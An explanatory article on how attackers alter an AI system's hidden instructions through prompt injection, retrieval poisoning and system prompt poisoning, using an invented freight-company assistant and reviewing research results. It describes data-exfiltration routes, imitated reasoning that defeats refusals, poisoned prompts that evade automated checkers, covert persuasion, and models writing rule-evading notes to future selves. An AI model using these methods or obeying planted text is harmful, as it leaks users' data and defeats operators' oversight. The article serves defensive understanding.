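# Altering an AI system's hidden instructions: how attackers cause data leaks and weaken safeguards, and what the evidence shows

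## What hidden instructions are and who can change them

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text to follow it. The user's question is only part of the text the model receives. The company behind the assistant puts instructions before the question, and the surrounding software may add documents, notes from earlier sessions and descriptions of programs the model can operate. Hidden instructions are all the text that steers the model this way but that the user does not normally see, whoever wrote it. Changing them changes what the assistant does, and its users may have no way to notice.

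Hidden text can make up a large share of what an AI system receives. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), a guide for developers who build on the company's models, describes the user's message as a small part of what Claude receives. Much of the rest comes from standing instructions, files about the project, task guides and saved memories.

### What the model receives

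A model's context is the whole sequence it receives before it produces its next output. In an invented example, staff at a freight company have an assistant that can send email and search the company's files, which include a shared drive and an archive of customers' emails. Dana, who works in accounts, asks the assistant to find the hotel limit for a trip to Rotterdam and email it to a colleague. While the model works on this, its context comes to hold six layers.

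| Layer | What it holds for Dana's request | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing rules: answer from company files, do not disclose salaries, do not send files outside the company | The IT department, the supplier of the model, anyone who gets into their accounts |
| Tool descriptions | What the file search and the email program do, and how to call them | Whoever made the tools |
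| Memory | Notes from Dana's earlier sessions, such as the colleague's address | The model, drawing on whatever it has read; Dana, if the product lets users edit notes |
| Conversation | Dana's messages and the assistant's replies | Dana, and the model |
| Retrieved passages | A paragraph of the travel policy, perhaps an old email from a hotel | Any employee who can save a file; any outsider whose email lands in the archive |
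| Tool results | The email program's delivery report | Whoever runs the tool or wrote the material it returns |

The system prompt is the set of instructions that a developer or operator places before every conversation, and it can have more than one author. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, separates system messages, which only OpenAI can add, from developer messages, which come from whoever builds the application. Users may be unaware of both, and developers may not know that a system message exists or what it contains. So the freight company's IT department, which writes the rules hidden from Dana, may not be able to see higher-level rules that also apply.

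A tool is a program that the model can call, and a model that can take actions through tools is an agent. The model calls a tool by writing text. It writes a message to the email program, for example, and the application runs the program, appends the response to the conversation, and runs the model again on the longer context. This repeats until the model marks its turn as finished, so new text keeps arriving after Dana has stopped typing. Tool descriptions can also contain instructions. Anthropic advises developers to move instructions on using a tool from the system prompt into the tool's description, so if the freight company bought its email program from a vendor, the vendor wrote part of the assistant's instructions.

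Memory consists of notes that an assistant saves in one session and reads in later ones. Anthropic used to encourage users of its coding product to save these notes themselves, but the product now saves them automatically. The model therefore writes some of its own hidden instructions, and it may not do so reliably. *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) describes an OpenAI disclosure about models that summarise long tasks so they can continue after their context is cleared. In one training run, OpenAI found 27 summaries containing text that resembled an attempt to get around the rules. A later context could inherit that text as part of its working notes.

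The travel policy reaches the model through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches documents that match a query and adds them to the context before the model answers. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps. Beforehand, software cuts the files into chunks and converts each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The system converts Dana's question into a vector too and finds the nearest chunks, often by the cosine of the angle between the vectors. Another model then re-orders those chunks more carefully, and the best few go into a single prompt with the question. The system chooses chunks by similarity of meaning, without checking who wrote them or why.

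Finally, the application joins the layers into one sequence of text for the model to read. Open-weight models, whose files anybody can download, come with a small program called a chat template that does this. The template also inserts markers showing where each message begins and what kind it is. Whoever writes the template can therefore add words to every conversation.

The markers matter because developers train models to rank the layers. In OpenAI's 2025 document, system messages outrank developer messages, which outrank the user's, while tool results and quoted text have no authority unless something higher up grants it. OpenAI revised the document in October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version has an updated ranking and a section on how a model should use memories and other context. In *OpenAI Updates Its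 Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice. Training aims to make models follow the ranking, but no mechanism enforces it the way a file permission stops an employee from opening a folder, and models sometimes follow text from the bottom of the order.

### Three routes of attack

An insider in the freight company's IT department may need only the editing rights that come with the job to rewrite the operator's instructions. An intruder has to get in first. In *System Prompt Poisoning*, Li, Guo and Cai (2025) list several ways to do this: exploiting a flaw in the application, exploiting a vulnerable library it depends on, or intercepting traffic between the application and the model.

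System prompt poisoning is the name for changing the system prompt itself, so that every later conversation is affected. Li and colleagues set it against prompt injection, which means placing text in a model's input so that the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of the operator's or user's. Write *f*(*s*, *x*) for the model's output given system prompt *s* and user message *x*. In their notation, prompt injection replaces one message *x* with an altered message *x′* so that

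*f*(*s*, *x′*) ≠ *f*(*s*, *x*).

System prompt poisoning leaves the users' messages alone and replaces *s* with *s′*, so that for every message *x* in some set *X*

*f*(*s′*, *x*) ≠ *f*(*s*, *x*).

This definition of an attack is loose because it requires only that the output differ. An honest edit by the IT department would satisfy it, and *X* may contain a single message. But the definition does capture the difference in reach. One edit changes the answers to Dana and everybody else, on questions the attacker never sees, until somebody notices and restores the text. The effect can also last through long conversations. In simulated sessions of 500 turns, Li and colleagues found that it barely weakened in models that reason step by step before answering, and only modestly in others.

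**Supplying components that are already altered.** The attacker publishes something that the freight company might install, such as a ready-made system prompt, an app with a prompt inside it, a tool with a doctored description or a model file with a doctored chat template. Li and colleagues identify app stores, marketplaces for software interfaces and community sites for sharing models as channels. The attacker needs no access to the company's systems, but somebody has to download the component, and the attacker usually cannot choose who. One upload can reach many organisations. The effect lasts as long as the component stays in use, and reinstalling it from the same source brings the effect back. If the added text is in the chat template, the IT department won't find it by rereading its own system prompt.

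**Planting text that the system will later read** requires the least of an attacker. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the injected text arrives through content that the model reads while working, such as a web page, email or file. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) classified the delivery methods in *Not what you've signed up for*. An attacker can put text on a public page, even text hidden from human visitors, and wait for a search to fetch it. An attacker can also email it directly or trick users into pasting it in themselves. Images can carry it too, if the model accepts them. To attack the freight company, a stranger would only have to email customer service, because the email goes into the archive that the assistant searches.

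Even after it enters the archive, any poisoned document must meet two conditions to affect an answer, according to Mu and colleagues. Its text has to be close enough to a user's question for the retriever to select it, and it then has to override the answer the model would otherwise have given. A planted email about hotels in Rotterdam might meet the first condition when Dana asks about travel but not when a colleague asks about customs forms.

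The planted text does not have to contain an instruction. In retrieval poisoning, an attacker plants or alters documents so that a retrieval system feeds them to the model. This includes a file that gives the wrong hotel limit. The model would then be doing what the operator asked, but with false information.

Planted text affects one task each time an assistant reads it, but it stays in place and can affect another task whenever a new question matches it. Greshake and colleagues noted that an injection copied into memory persists from one session to the next, and that an assistant that both reads and sends email could spread an injection to other people like a computer worm. If Dana's assistant saves a planted sentence as a note, the effect is close to rewriting the system prompt for one employee, even though the attacker never had access to the real one.

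### Three harms

The first harm is leaked data. Security specialists use the term exfiltration for moving private data to a place where the attacker can read it. Dana's assistant could do this because it can find the payroll file and send email. Removing the email tool would close the most direct route, but Greshake and colleagues also describe indirect channels, as well as attacks in which the chatbot persuades users to hand over their details.

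A second harm is weakened safeguards. A safeguard is any training, instruction or filter meant to stop a system from producing harmful output or actions. How hard it is to remove depends greatly on where it is located. The freight company's rule against disclosing salaries is a line in the system prompt, so a person with editing rights can delete it. A refusal to help build weapons comes from the model's training, and an attacker who works only through text has to overcome it. OpenAI's 2025 document places its most serious prohibitions at a level that no message should be able to override. Weakening a safeguard is often a step toward a leak or a harmful action.

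The last is serving an attacker's goal, such as by giving biased advice or taking a harmful action. The assistant might steer staff towards one hotel chain, or send the accounts team fraudulent bank details for a supplier. Greshake and colleagues list false summaries, suppressed sources, undisclosed advertising, links to fraudulent sites and attacks that make the assistant useless. Biased advice may be the hardest of these for Dana to catch, because a paid recommendation reads like any other.

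The legitimate author of the hidden text can also cause this last kind of harm. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI points to its commitment never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. The 2025 document encourages outside developers to follow the same principles but does not require them to.

### Reading a system prompt and changing it

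Prompt leakage lets someone read a system prompt but doesn't change it. *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense* (2025) uses a related distinction, drawn by Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro in 2022, between goal hijacking, in which an attacker's input replaces the model's assigned task, and prompt leaking, in which the input makes the model print its instructions. Users have made well-known products leak their prompts. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) cites two cases from 2023: Microsoft's Bing Chat, whose prompt revealed the codename "Sydney", and Snapchat's My AI.

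How much a leak matters depends mostly on what the operator put in the prompt. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, part of a widely used list of security risks, argues that disclosure is not the real danger. It advises operators not to treat the prompt as a secret or a security control, and not to put passwords in it. Anyone who uses a system for long enough can infer most of its rules from its answers. The advice is sound, but operators do not always follow it. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* describes prompts that in many cases contain credentials, so leaking them is itself a data breach.

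For the others, a leak mainly saves the attacker guesswork. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) treats it as reconnaissance. The freight company's prompt would show an outsider which tools the assistant has, the exact wording of the operator's bans, and perhaps that the assistant can send email to addresses inside the company without confirmation. The outsider could then tailor a planted email to those details. OWASP outlines a similar scenario in which an attacker extracts a prompt that bans external links and running code, then uses prompt injection to get past the bans.

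Prompt injection adds competing text to the context but doesn't change the stored prompt, so the next conversation starts from the prompt as the operator wrote it. OWASP blurs the distinction between the two when it says on its page that prompt injection can "alter the system prompt".

### Early history

The company Preamble privately reported the flaw to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, as it later disclosed in *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). The public learned of it in September, when Riley Goodside posted examples in which a line of user text made OpenAI's GPT-3 model abandon a translation task. The next day the programmer Simon Willison named the flaw in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022) and compared it to SQL injection, an old weakness of programs that paste a user's text into a database command. Developers were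 building GPT-3 applications in much the same way, by adding user input to a fixed prompt. Willison hoped for an equivalent of the standard database remedy, which sends the command and the data separately, but by April 2023 he considered it extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the language models of the time. Within days of Willison's 2022 post, Twitter users were making a recruitment company's bot issue threats and recite its own instructions. In all these cases the attacker was the person typing. In February 2023 Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker need not be the user, and demonstrated it on Bing Chat, among other systems.

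## Why a model obeys text it was only meant to read

Sending commands and data separately prevents SQL injection because the database never runs the data as a command. A language model has no separate input for data. The application joins the operator's rules, the user's question and a stranger's email into one sequence, and the model processes all of it in the same way.

### One sequence, many authors

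The sequence consists of tokens, short pieces of text such as a word or part of a word. The model first turns each token into a vector, using the same table wherever the token came from. "Send" in the operator's rules and "send" in a stranger's email therefore start out as the same vector. In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) found that between 62% and 82% of the distinct tokens in collections of published system prompts also appeared in ordinary users' messages, depending on which model's vocabulary they used.

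After that the tokens influence one another. Through a mechanism called attention, the model builds a new vector at each position from a weighted sum over the positions before it and its own. Pant and colleagues split this sum by source. In simplified form, at the position where the model chooses its next token,

*h* = Σ<sub>trusted</sub> *α*<sub>j</sub>*v*<sub>j</sub> + Σ<sub>untrusted</sub> *α*<sub>j</sub>*v*<sub>j</sub>,

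where *v*<sub>j</sub> is what position *j* contributes and *α*<sub>j</sub> is the weight it gets. The model works out the weights from the text itself. Nothing in the architecture holds the second sum at zero, and a designer who forced it to zero would make the assistant useless, because the hotel limit Dana wants is in there.

Developers rely on the chat template's role markers to separate text from different sources. These markers are also tokens in the sequence, and they affect the answer only through what the model learned about them in training.

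A stricter barrier would also require a way to tell which text counts as an instruction, and that depends on the situation. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) treats every message as having an instruction component and a data component, both of which depend on context. For example, if the travel policy tells staff to attach a receipt, the assistant should report that sentence when Dana asks what the policy requires, but act on it when Dana asks it to file a claim the way the policy directs.

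### What the formal definitions capture

Li and colleagues describe the two main attacks with formulas that don't show this shared sequence. They write the output as *f*(*s*, *x*), where *s* is the system prompt and *x* is the message. Prompt injection alters *x*, while system prompt poisoning replaces *s* with *s′*.

The loose test in these definitions, any change of output, has a further problem. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the output can differ between two runs when nobody has changed anything. A more useful definition would name a set *G* of outputs that serve the attacker and compare probabilities:

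Pr[*f*(*s′*, *x*) ∈ *G*] − Pr[*f*(*s*, *x*) ∈ *G*],

averaged over the messages that users actually send. For the freight company, *G* might be every answer that recommends a particular hotel chain. Li and colleagues come close to this in their experiments, where they count wrong answers to mathematics and programming problems.

The notation also gives *f* two separate arguments, but the model receives them as one sequence, *s* followed by *x*. Both attacks change part of that sequence. They differ in how many conversations contain the changed part and in how much authority the model gives it. Developers try to control that authority through training.

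### Training a ranking into the model

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued that models often gave a stranger's text the same priority as the operator's. They compared this to an operating system that runs every program with full administrator rights. To fix it, they trained the model to rank its sources by priority.

The researchers trained the model on two kinds of examples. In the first, the lower-ranked instructions fit the higher-ranked ones, as when a customer asks a sales bot to speak Spanish, and the model should follow them. To make these examples, the researchers split a request into pieces, placed the pieces at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if the whole request had come from the top rank. In the second, the instructions conflicted, and they trained the model to give the answer it would have given without seeing the lower-ranked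 one. They treated every instruction found in web pages and tool results as conflicting.

*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that models learn a fixed set of fewer than five ranks. These ranks are too coarse for tool results. The freight company's travel policy and a stranger's email both reach the model as tool results, so they have the same rank, even though the company trusts its policy far more than the email.

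Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a later OpenAI project, put the ranking as a formula. The order is system, developer, user, tool. Let *B*<sub>0</sub> be the set of all possible responses, and let *C*<sub>i</sub> be the responses that satisfy the instructions of the *i*-th source. Then, going down the ranking,

*B*<sub>i</sub> = *B*<sub>i−1</sub> ∩ *C*<sub>i</sub> if any response is left, and *B*<sub>i</sub> = *B*<sub>i−1</sub> otherwise.

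Each source of instructions can narrow the set of acceptable responses, but the model should ignore a source whose demands would leave none. If the operator forbids sending files outside the company, the model should ignore a planted email asking it to send the payroll file to an outside address. Taken literally, this rule is too permissive, because a stranger's email could add any demand that no higher-priority source had ruled out. Wallace and colleagues avoided this by having the model ignore all instructions in tool results.

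This kind of training helps against attacks from lower-ranked sources. Paid attackers succeeded against Guo and colleagues' model on 36.2% of tasks before the training and 11.7% after it.

Once an attacker has changed the operator's prompt, though, the same rule benefits the attacker. Suppose the new text requires the assistant to recommend one hotel chain, and Dana asks for the cheapest room in Rotterdam, which belongs to another chain. The model follows the altered prompt and disregards Dana's request. Wallace and colleagues assumed that only the application's developer can provide the system message. An insider, an intruder or a doctored chat template breaks that assumption, and the model then gives the attacker's text the priority it was trained to give the operator's.

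Training a model to follow its system prompt more closely probably also makes it more likely to obey a malicious one. Many of the exercises in *IH-Challenge* reward the model for following an arbitrary rule, such as including a certain word, and a short program checks the answer regardless of the rule's purpose. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) presents closer obedience to safety rules in the system prompt as one of the benefits. Those tests used honest rules, so closer obedience to a malicious prompt is an inference, but it seems fairly safe because the model receives the text under the operator's marker with no record of who last edited it.

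The hard rules that OpenAI places above developers' instructions should still apply, so altering those instructions should not get the model to help make a bomb.

### How a model tells who is speaking

A ranking of sources is useful only if the model can tell which source a passage came from. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined whether models can do this by looking inside four open-weight models with 20 billion to 120 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

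The probe was a simple classifier that took a model's internal vectors as input and estimated, for any token, the probability that the model represented it as belonging to each role. In ordinary conversations, text that follows a user marker nearly always sounds like a user, so a probe trained on them could have relied on style instead of the marker. The researchers therefore took passages of web text that did not come from chats and made five versions of each, marked as system text, user text, the model's private reasoning, the model's reply or a tool result. Because the words were the same in all five versions, the probe could learn only how the marker changed the vectors.

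Next the researchers made markers and style disagree. In a short conversation about gardening, the probe classed the model's reasoning as reasoning with an average probability of 85%. The average was 83% after they removed every marker, and 85% after they marked the entire conversation as the user's. They also marked the users' text in 200 real conversations as tool output, which is how a planted instruction reaches an agent. The four models still represented it as user text with a probability of 76% to 88%, and as tool output with a probability below 20%. Markers and style appear to feed the same internal signal, and style appears to have the stronger effect.

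Ye and colleagues then checked whether this signal correlates with the models' behaviour. In one attack, they added text that imitated the model's own reasoning to a harmful request. The attack succeeded about 60% of the time across six models that almost always refused the requests alone. It worked about as well when the imitated reasoning was absurd, so the quality of the argument mattered little. When a second model reworded the text to keep the argument but remove the imitated style, success fell from 61% to 10%.

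Another experiment is closer to the freight company's situation. An agent with access to a file of secrets had to summarise a web page that contained a planted command to upload the file. The researchers kept the command fixed and varied the words around it in 212 ways. Before the model wrote anything, they measured how strongly the command registered as user text. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent complied 2% of the time in the group where it registered least and 70% of the time in the group where it registered most. The researchers suggest that a mismatch between the marked role and the measured role might serve as a warning.

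It is less certain how far this explains failures in the largest commercial models. The imitation attack also worked on several of OpenAI's commercial models, but the internal measurements come only from the four open-weight ones. In both experiments, the internal signal and the outcome changed together when the wording was changed. This is consistent with the signal causing the outcome, but the new wording could also have changed behaviour in some other way. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes a different failure, in which the model gives a lower-ranked request too much weight against the system prompt. Both failures may occur, and they would need different fixes, since clearer labelling of sources would help with the first but do little for the second.

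The probes also showed that the further a token was from the start of the sequence, the less the model represented it as system text. Adding system markers did not change this. This may be why models tend to follow long system prompts less reliably. If the freight company's rule about salaries comes at the end of a long list, the model may give it less authority than the IT department expects.

### Three conditions for data theft

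A model can follow a planted instruction without leaking any data. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: the system has access to private data, takes in content that an attacker can influence, and can send data out.

The freight company's assistant meets all three conditions. It can open the payroll file, its archive holds email from anyone who has written to customer service, and it can send email. The operator's rule against sending files outside the company is a sentence in the system prompt, so it makes a leak less likely, but the assistant is still able to send the files.

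Taking away any one of the conditions would stop this kind of theft, but each is harder to remove than it looks:

- **Private data.** Without company files the assistant could not answer Dana's question. The IT department could exclude the payroll file, which would leave less to steal.
- **Untrusted content.** The department could drop the customer archive from the search. The shared drive probably still holds suppliers' invoices and job applicants' CVs, and outsiders wrote those too.
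- **A way out.** The department could restrict the email program to company addresses, in the program's own code, where no text can argue with it. Willison also counts web requests, images that load from another site and links that a user might click, so it would have to deal with those as well.

Vendors have mostly chosen the last of these. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such theft, and reports that vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. These fixes leave the model as easy to mislead as before. They also don't protect customers who connect tools from different suppliers, since no single vendor controls the combination.

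The three conditions cover only theft through planted text. An insider who edits the system prompt does not need the second condition, because the instruction is already in the operator's own layer. An attacker who wants the company to act on false information needs neither private data nor a way to send data out. For example, a planted invoice with the wrong bank details causes a loss when the accounts team pays it.

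### Whether the flaw is inherent

Almost no one in this dispute expects a model that never follows a planted instruction. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reports that OWASP's Ariel Fogel still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in June 2026. The dispute is over whether training can make failures rare enough to tolerate.

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post, that a language model has no inherent distinction between instructions and data because it only ever predicts the next token. Databases treat commands and data differently, so engineers can enforce the difference. Training a model to prefer instructions over data, or marking the data, tries to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. David C compares the model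 to a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its special powers for someone who lacks them. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers a language model inherently confusable. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

Pant and colleagues tried to prove this intuition. They require decisions such as refusing a request or calling a tool to depend on what untrusted text means, not on how it is encoded. Two versions of a request with the same meaning must therefore lead to the same decision.

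1. Trusted and untrusted text produce overlapping internal vectors. If the two kinds are equally common, even the best possible classifier mistakes one for the other with probability ½(1 − *TV*), where *TV* measures how far apart the two distributions are: 0 if they are identical, 1 if they never overlap. With any overlap, the error is above zero.
2. Untrusted text enters the sum from which the model computes its decisions.
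3. There are endlessly many ways to write a request with the same meaning, and training covers a finite number of them. Correct behaviour on those cannot guarantee correct behaviour on the rest.

Pant and colleagues conclude that no method working only inside such a model can guarantee the property. Their conclusion depends mostly on the last step of the proof, which shows only that finite training leaves the other versions unverified, not that one of them fails. The proof also gives no failure rate. In a small trial, they tried five attack techniques on two models, and both models refused the harmful request every time.

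The proof does not apply if separate networks process trusted and untrusted text, if the architecture keeps untrusted text out of the computations that control decisions, or if a program outside the model decides which tool calls to allow. One early design, ASIDE, gives instruction tokens and data tokens different vectors from the first layer on. The flaw therefore comes from a very common way of building models and is not inherent to all language models. Even perfect separation would not stop system prompt poisoning, because the altered text would arrive as trusted input.

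*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) proves a similar limit on wrappers, programs that rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. Suppose a wrapper leaves every safe prompt unchanged and gives similar prompts similar rewrites. It can then make only small changes to unsafe prompts close to the border between safe and unsafe. At least one prompt exactly on the border must pass through unchanged, and under a further condition some unsafe prompts beyond it stay unsafe after rewriting. The theorem does not cover filters that block suspicious text outright, because it assumes gradual change and blocking is abrupt.

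Evidence about how models resist attacks may matter more than either theorem. Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways a model could ignore a planted command. It could register that the text came from a tool, which would protect it however the attacker phrased the command, or it could recognise a familiar attack. Their results suggest that models rely on familiarity, which leaves them vulnerable to new phrasings. Training on more examples may not fix this. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, describes research in which training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times.

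Companies that build agents argue instead that the risk can be managed. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) says the problem will probably never be fully solved and compares it to scams against people. Companies let staff open email even though some will fall for a fraud, and they manage the risk with training, checks and limits on what one person can do. To make attacks steadily harder, OpenAI trained a model to find successful injections against its browser agent, then trained the agent to resist them. Some results support this approach. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model had the best score yet on an outside prompt injection benchmark by Gray Swan. Recorded harm also seems modest so far, although OWASP still ranks the flaw first among risks to language-model applications (Coker, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest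 LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*).

The comparison with scams is imperfect because a fraudster who fools one employee has to start again with the next, while a text that works on one copy of a model has a good chance of working on others, and thousands of customers may run the same model. Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. If a defence fails once in ten thousand attempts on average, an attacker who can make ten thousand attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

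Real attempts are not independent, and their success depends heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, at least one success in 200 would have been practically certain, so some cases evidently resisted repeated attack. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was still 57.1%.

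On this evidence, training reduces how often a model obeys text it was only meant to read, but nobody can yet show that a model reading one undivided sequence is safe from a new phrasing of the attack. The acceptable failure rate depends on what the model can do when it fails. An occasional bad summary of the travel policy is a nuisance, but even a low failure rate puts the payroll file at serious risk when any stranger can email the archive as often as they like. David C recommends limits that do not depend on the model's judgement. One is a rule that came out of a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model processing text from some party should have only that party's privileges. Dana's assistant would lose access to the payroll file and the email program as soon as it opened a customer's message. It could still repeat a false hotel limit from that message, and the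 rule would not restrain an insider who had rewritten the system prompt, since an insider's privileges include the files.

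## Experiments that rewrite the system prompt

A model trained to rank instructions by their source can be expected to follow its system prompt even after an attacker has altered it. Several research groups have tested this by writing altered prompts themselves and running them on models they control. Their experiments therefore measure the damage an altered prompt causes, but not how hard it is to reach a real company's prompt.

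### Wrong answers to every question

Li and colleagues measured damage by the share of correct answers, which is easy to score. They gave models 500 mathematics problems and a standard set of programming tasks under a clean system prompt and a poisoned one, and compared the results.

The researchers poisoned the system prompt in three ways. Brute-force poisoning adds a direct instruction that contradicts the task. In-context poisoning adds examples with wrong answers, because models pick up patterns from examples. Chain-of-thought poisoning also adds faulty reasoning for each wrong answer, such as treating the digits after a decimal point as a whole number, so that 7.18 seems larger than 7.8. A helper model wrote all of this text, taking about two seconds for a direct instruction and more than five minutes for the faulty reasoning.

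The extra effort gained little. The plain order alone had these effects when every question was a fresh request:

| Model | Maths, honest prompt | Maths, poisoned | Programming, honest prompt | Programming, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning on | 93.2% | 0.8% | 95.7% | 8.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.4% | 3.0% | 97.0% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning off | 89.6% | 25.2% | 89.0% | 18.9% |
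| GPT-4o-mini | 76.4% | 37.4% | 90.2% | 16.5% |

Li and colleagues count these as four models, although two are the same model with step-by-step reasoning switched on and off. They conclude that reasoning makes a model more vulnerable. The maths results fit that conclusion, but GPT-4o-mini may instead have ignored the bad instruction more often because it is worse at following instructions. The gap between the two groups is much smaller on programming.

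The effect was weaker in continuing conversations, where earlier exchanges also influence the model's answers. It was weakest when the prompt also lacked the marker identifying it as a system prompt. In that setting, chain-of-thought poisoning lowered GPT-4o-mini's maths accuracy only from 79.6% to 62.4%. Even in the 500-turn sessions, the reasoning models' maths accuracy mostly stayed below 15%, and the other models remained well below their normal scores.

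Users could do little to counteract the altered system prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash still failed at maths when the user's message included correct worked examples or asked it to think step by step. Repeating the honest instructions in every user message did not help either. This is roughly the result to expect from the training Wallace and colleagues describe, which ranks user messages below the system prompt.

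These results all concern lost accuracy; Li and colleagues did not test whether a poisoned prompt makes a model leak data or drop its safeguards. The damage is also easy to notice. If the freight company's assistant began getting nearly every sum wrong, Dana's department would see the problem within the hour, and the IT department would look at the prompt. An attacker who wants an altered prompt to stay in place needs a narrower change.

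### Changes that act only on chosen questions

Pham and Le (2026), in *PARASITE*, built system prompts that work normally until a user asks about a particular subject, such as whom to vote for in a US presidential election. In their scenario, an attacker uploads a helpful-looking prompt to a public marketplace and waits for people to install it.

An earlier version of the work, Pham and Le's *SPECTRE* (2025), gives the details. For each target question, a program searched for a prompt that made the model answer 10 rewordings of the question wrongly while still answering 20 unrelated questions correctly. The search needed no access to the model's internals and cost about two dollars per target. Pham and Le then tested each prompt on 100 new rewordings of the target question and 1,000 other general-knowledge questions.

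They scored the answers with F1, which measures how closely the words of an answer match those of a reference answer. Let *p* be the share of the words in the model's answer that also appear in the reference, and *r* the share of the words in the reference that also appear in the model's answer. Then

F1 = 2*pr* / (*p* + *r*).

If the reference is "Erasmus Bridge" and the model answers "Erasmus Bridge in Rotterdam", then precision (*p*) is 2/4, recall (*r*) is 2/2 and F1 is about 0.67, or 67 on Pham and Le's scale of 0 to 100. An answer that shares no words with the reference scores 0. Because F1 gives partial credit, a fall of 70 points does not mean that exactly 70% of answers became wrong.

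The published abstract reports a fall of up to 70% on targeted questions, which is a best case for the attacker. In the earlier version, compared with a prompt written by hand, the scores were:

| Model | Targeted questions, hand-written prompt | Targeted questions, poisoned prompt | Other questions, hand-written prompt | Other questions, poisoned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 100.0 | 28.2 | 52.1 | 44.0 |
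| Llama 2 13B | 96.5 | 32.7 | 85.0 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.3 | 52.4 | 68.2 | 71.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 99.6 | 69.5 | 69.2 | 61.0 |

Pham and Le describe the loss of general ability as minimal, which is fair for GPT-4o-mini. But Llama 2 13B lost 18 points on questions the attack did not target, a drop that regular users might well notice. The commercial models were harder to hijack, and the figures for each are based on only ten target questions.

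Pham and Le tried a more ambitious attack, making a model give one particular wrong answer to questions on subjects such as politics, health, history and conspiracy theories. They built the prompts using questions with two options, then asked the models to answer freely. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers matched the attacker's choice with an F1 score of 84, and GPT-4o-mini's with a score of 52.5.

A conditional change is hard to find by testing. Suppose the freight company tests such a prompt with 200 randomly chosen questions before installing it. If one question in 10,000 triggers the change, the test has about a 2% chance of triggering it. Even then, the tester would see a single wrong answer, which would look like an ordinary mistake by the model.

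Reading the prompt may not help much either. The search leaves small spelling mistakes in the text, but legitimate system prompts contain those too. When Pham and Le ran GPT-5 and several other automatic checkers on the prompts, the checkers flagged fewer than 7%. GPT-5 flagged about 81% of the prompts from an older method that adds visible gibberish. Nobody has tested whether a careful person would do better. The experiments also covered only single questions, not conversations.

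A rare trigger also limits what the attacker gets. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) measured this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot that ran on Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V3.2, and had 3,160 people use it in its normal form for four weeks. Then, for some of them, they changed the system prompt so that the chatbot argued against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The chatbot was told to do this only when there was a natural opening, and at most once per conversation.

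After five weeks, only a third of this group had had a conversation that mentioned basic income, so the researchers added an economics story to the news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page for all participants. By the end of the eighth week, the share had risen to only 60%. The group's views moved by 0.034 standard deviations, about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, an estimate barely distinguishable from zero. Other participants had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study, which moved their views by 0.36 standard deviations.

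The chatbots could evidently persuade people when the subject came up. Earlier in the study, the researchers had paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, and a prompt favouring social media shifted their views by 0.168 standard deviations. The researchers also designed the secret campaign to be subtle. A second model checked each mention of basic income, and the software deleted closing paragraphs that seemed forced. A blunter prompt would have reached more people but been easier to notice. In May 2025, people noticed when xAI's chatbot Grok brought up South African politics in unrelated conversations.

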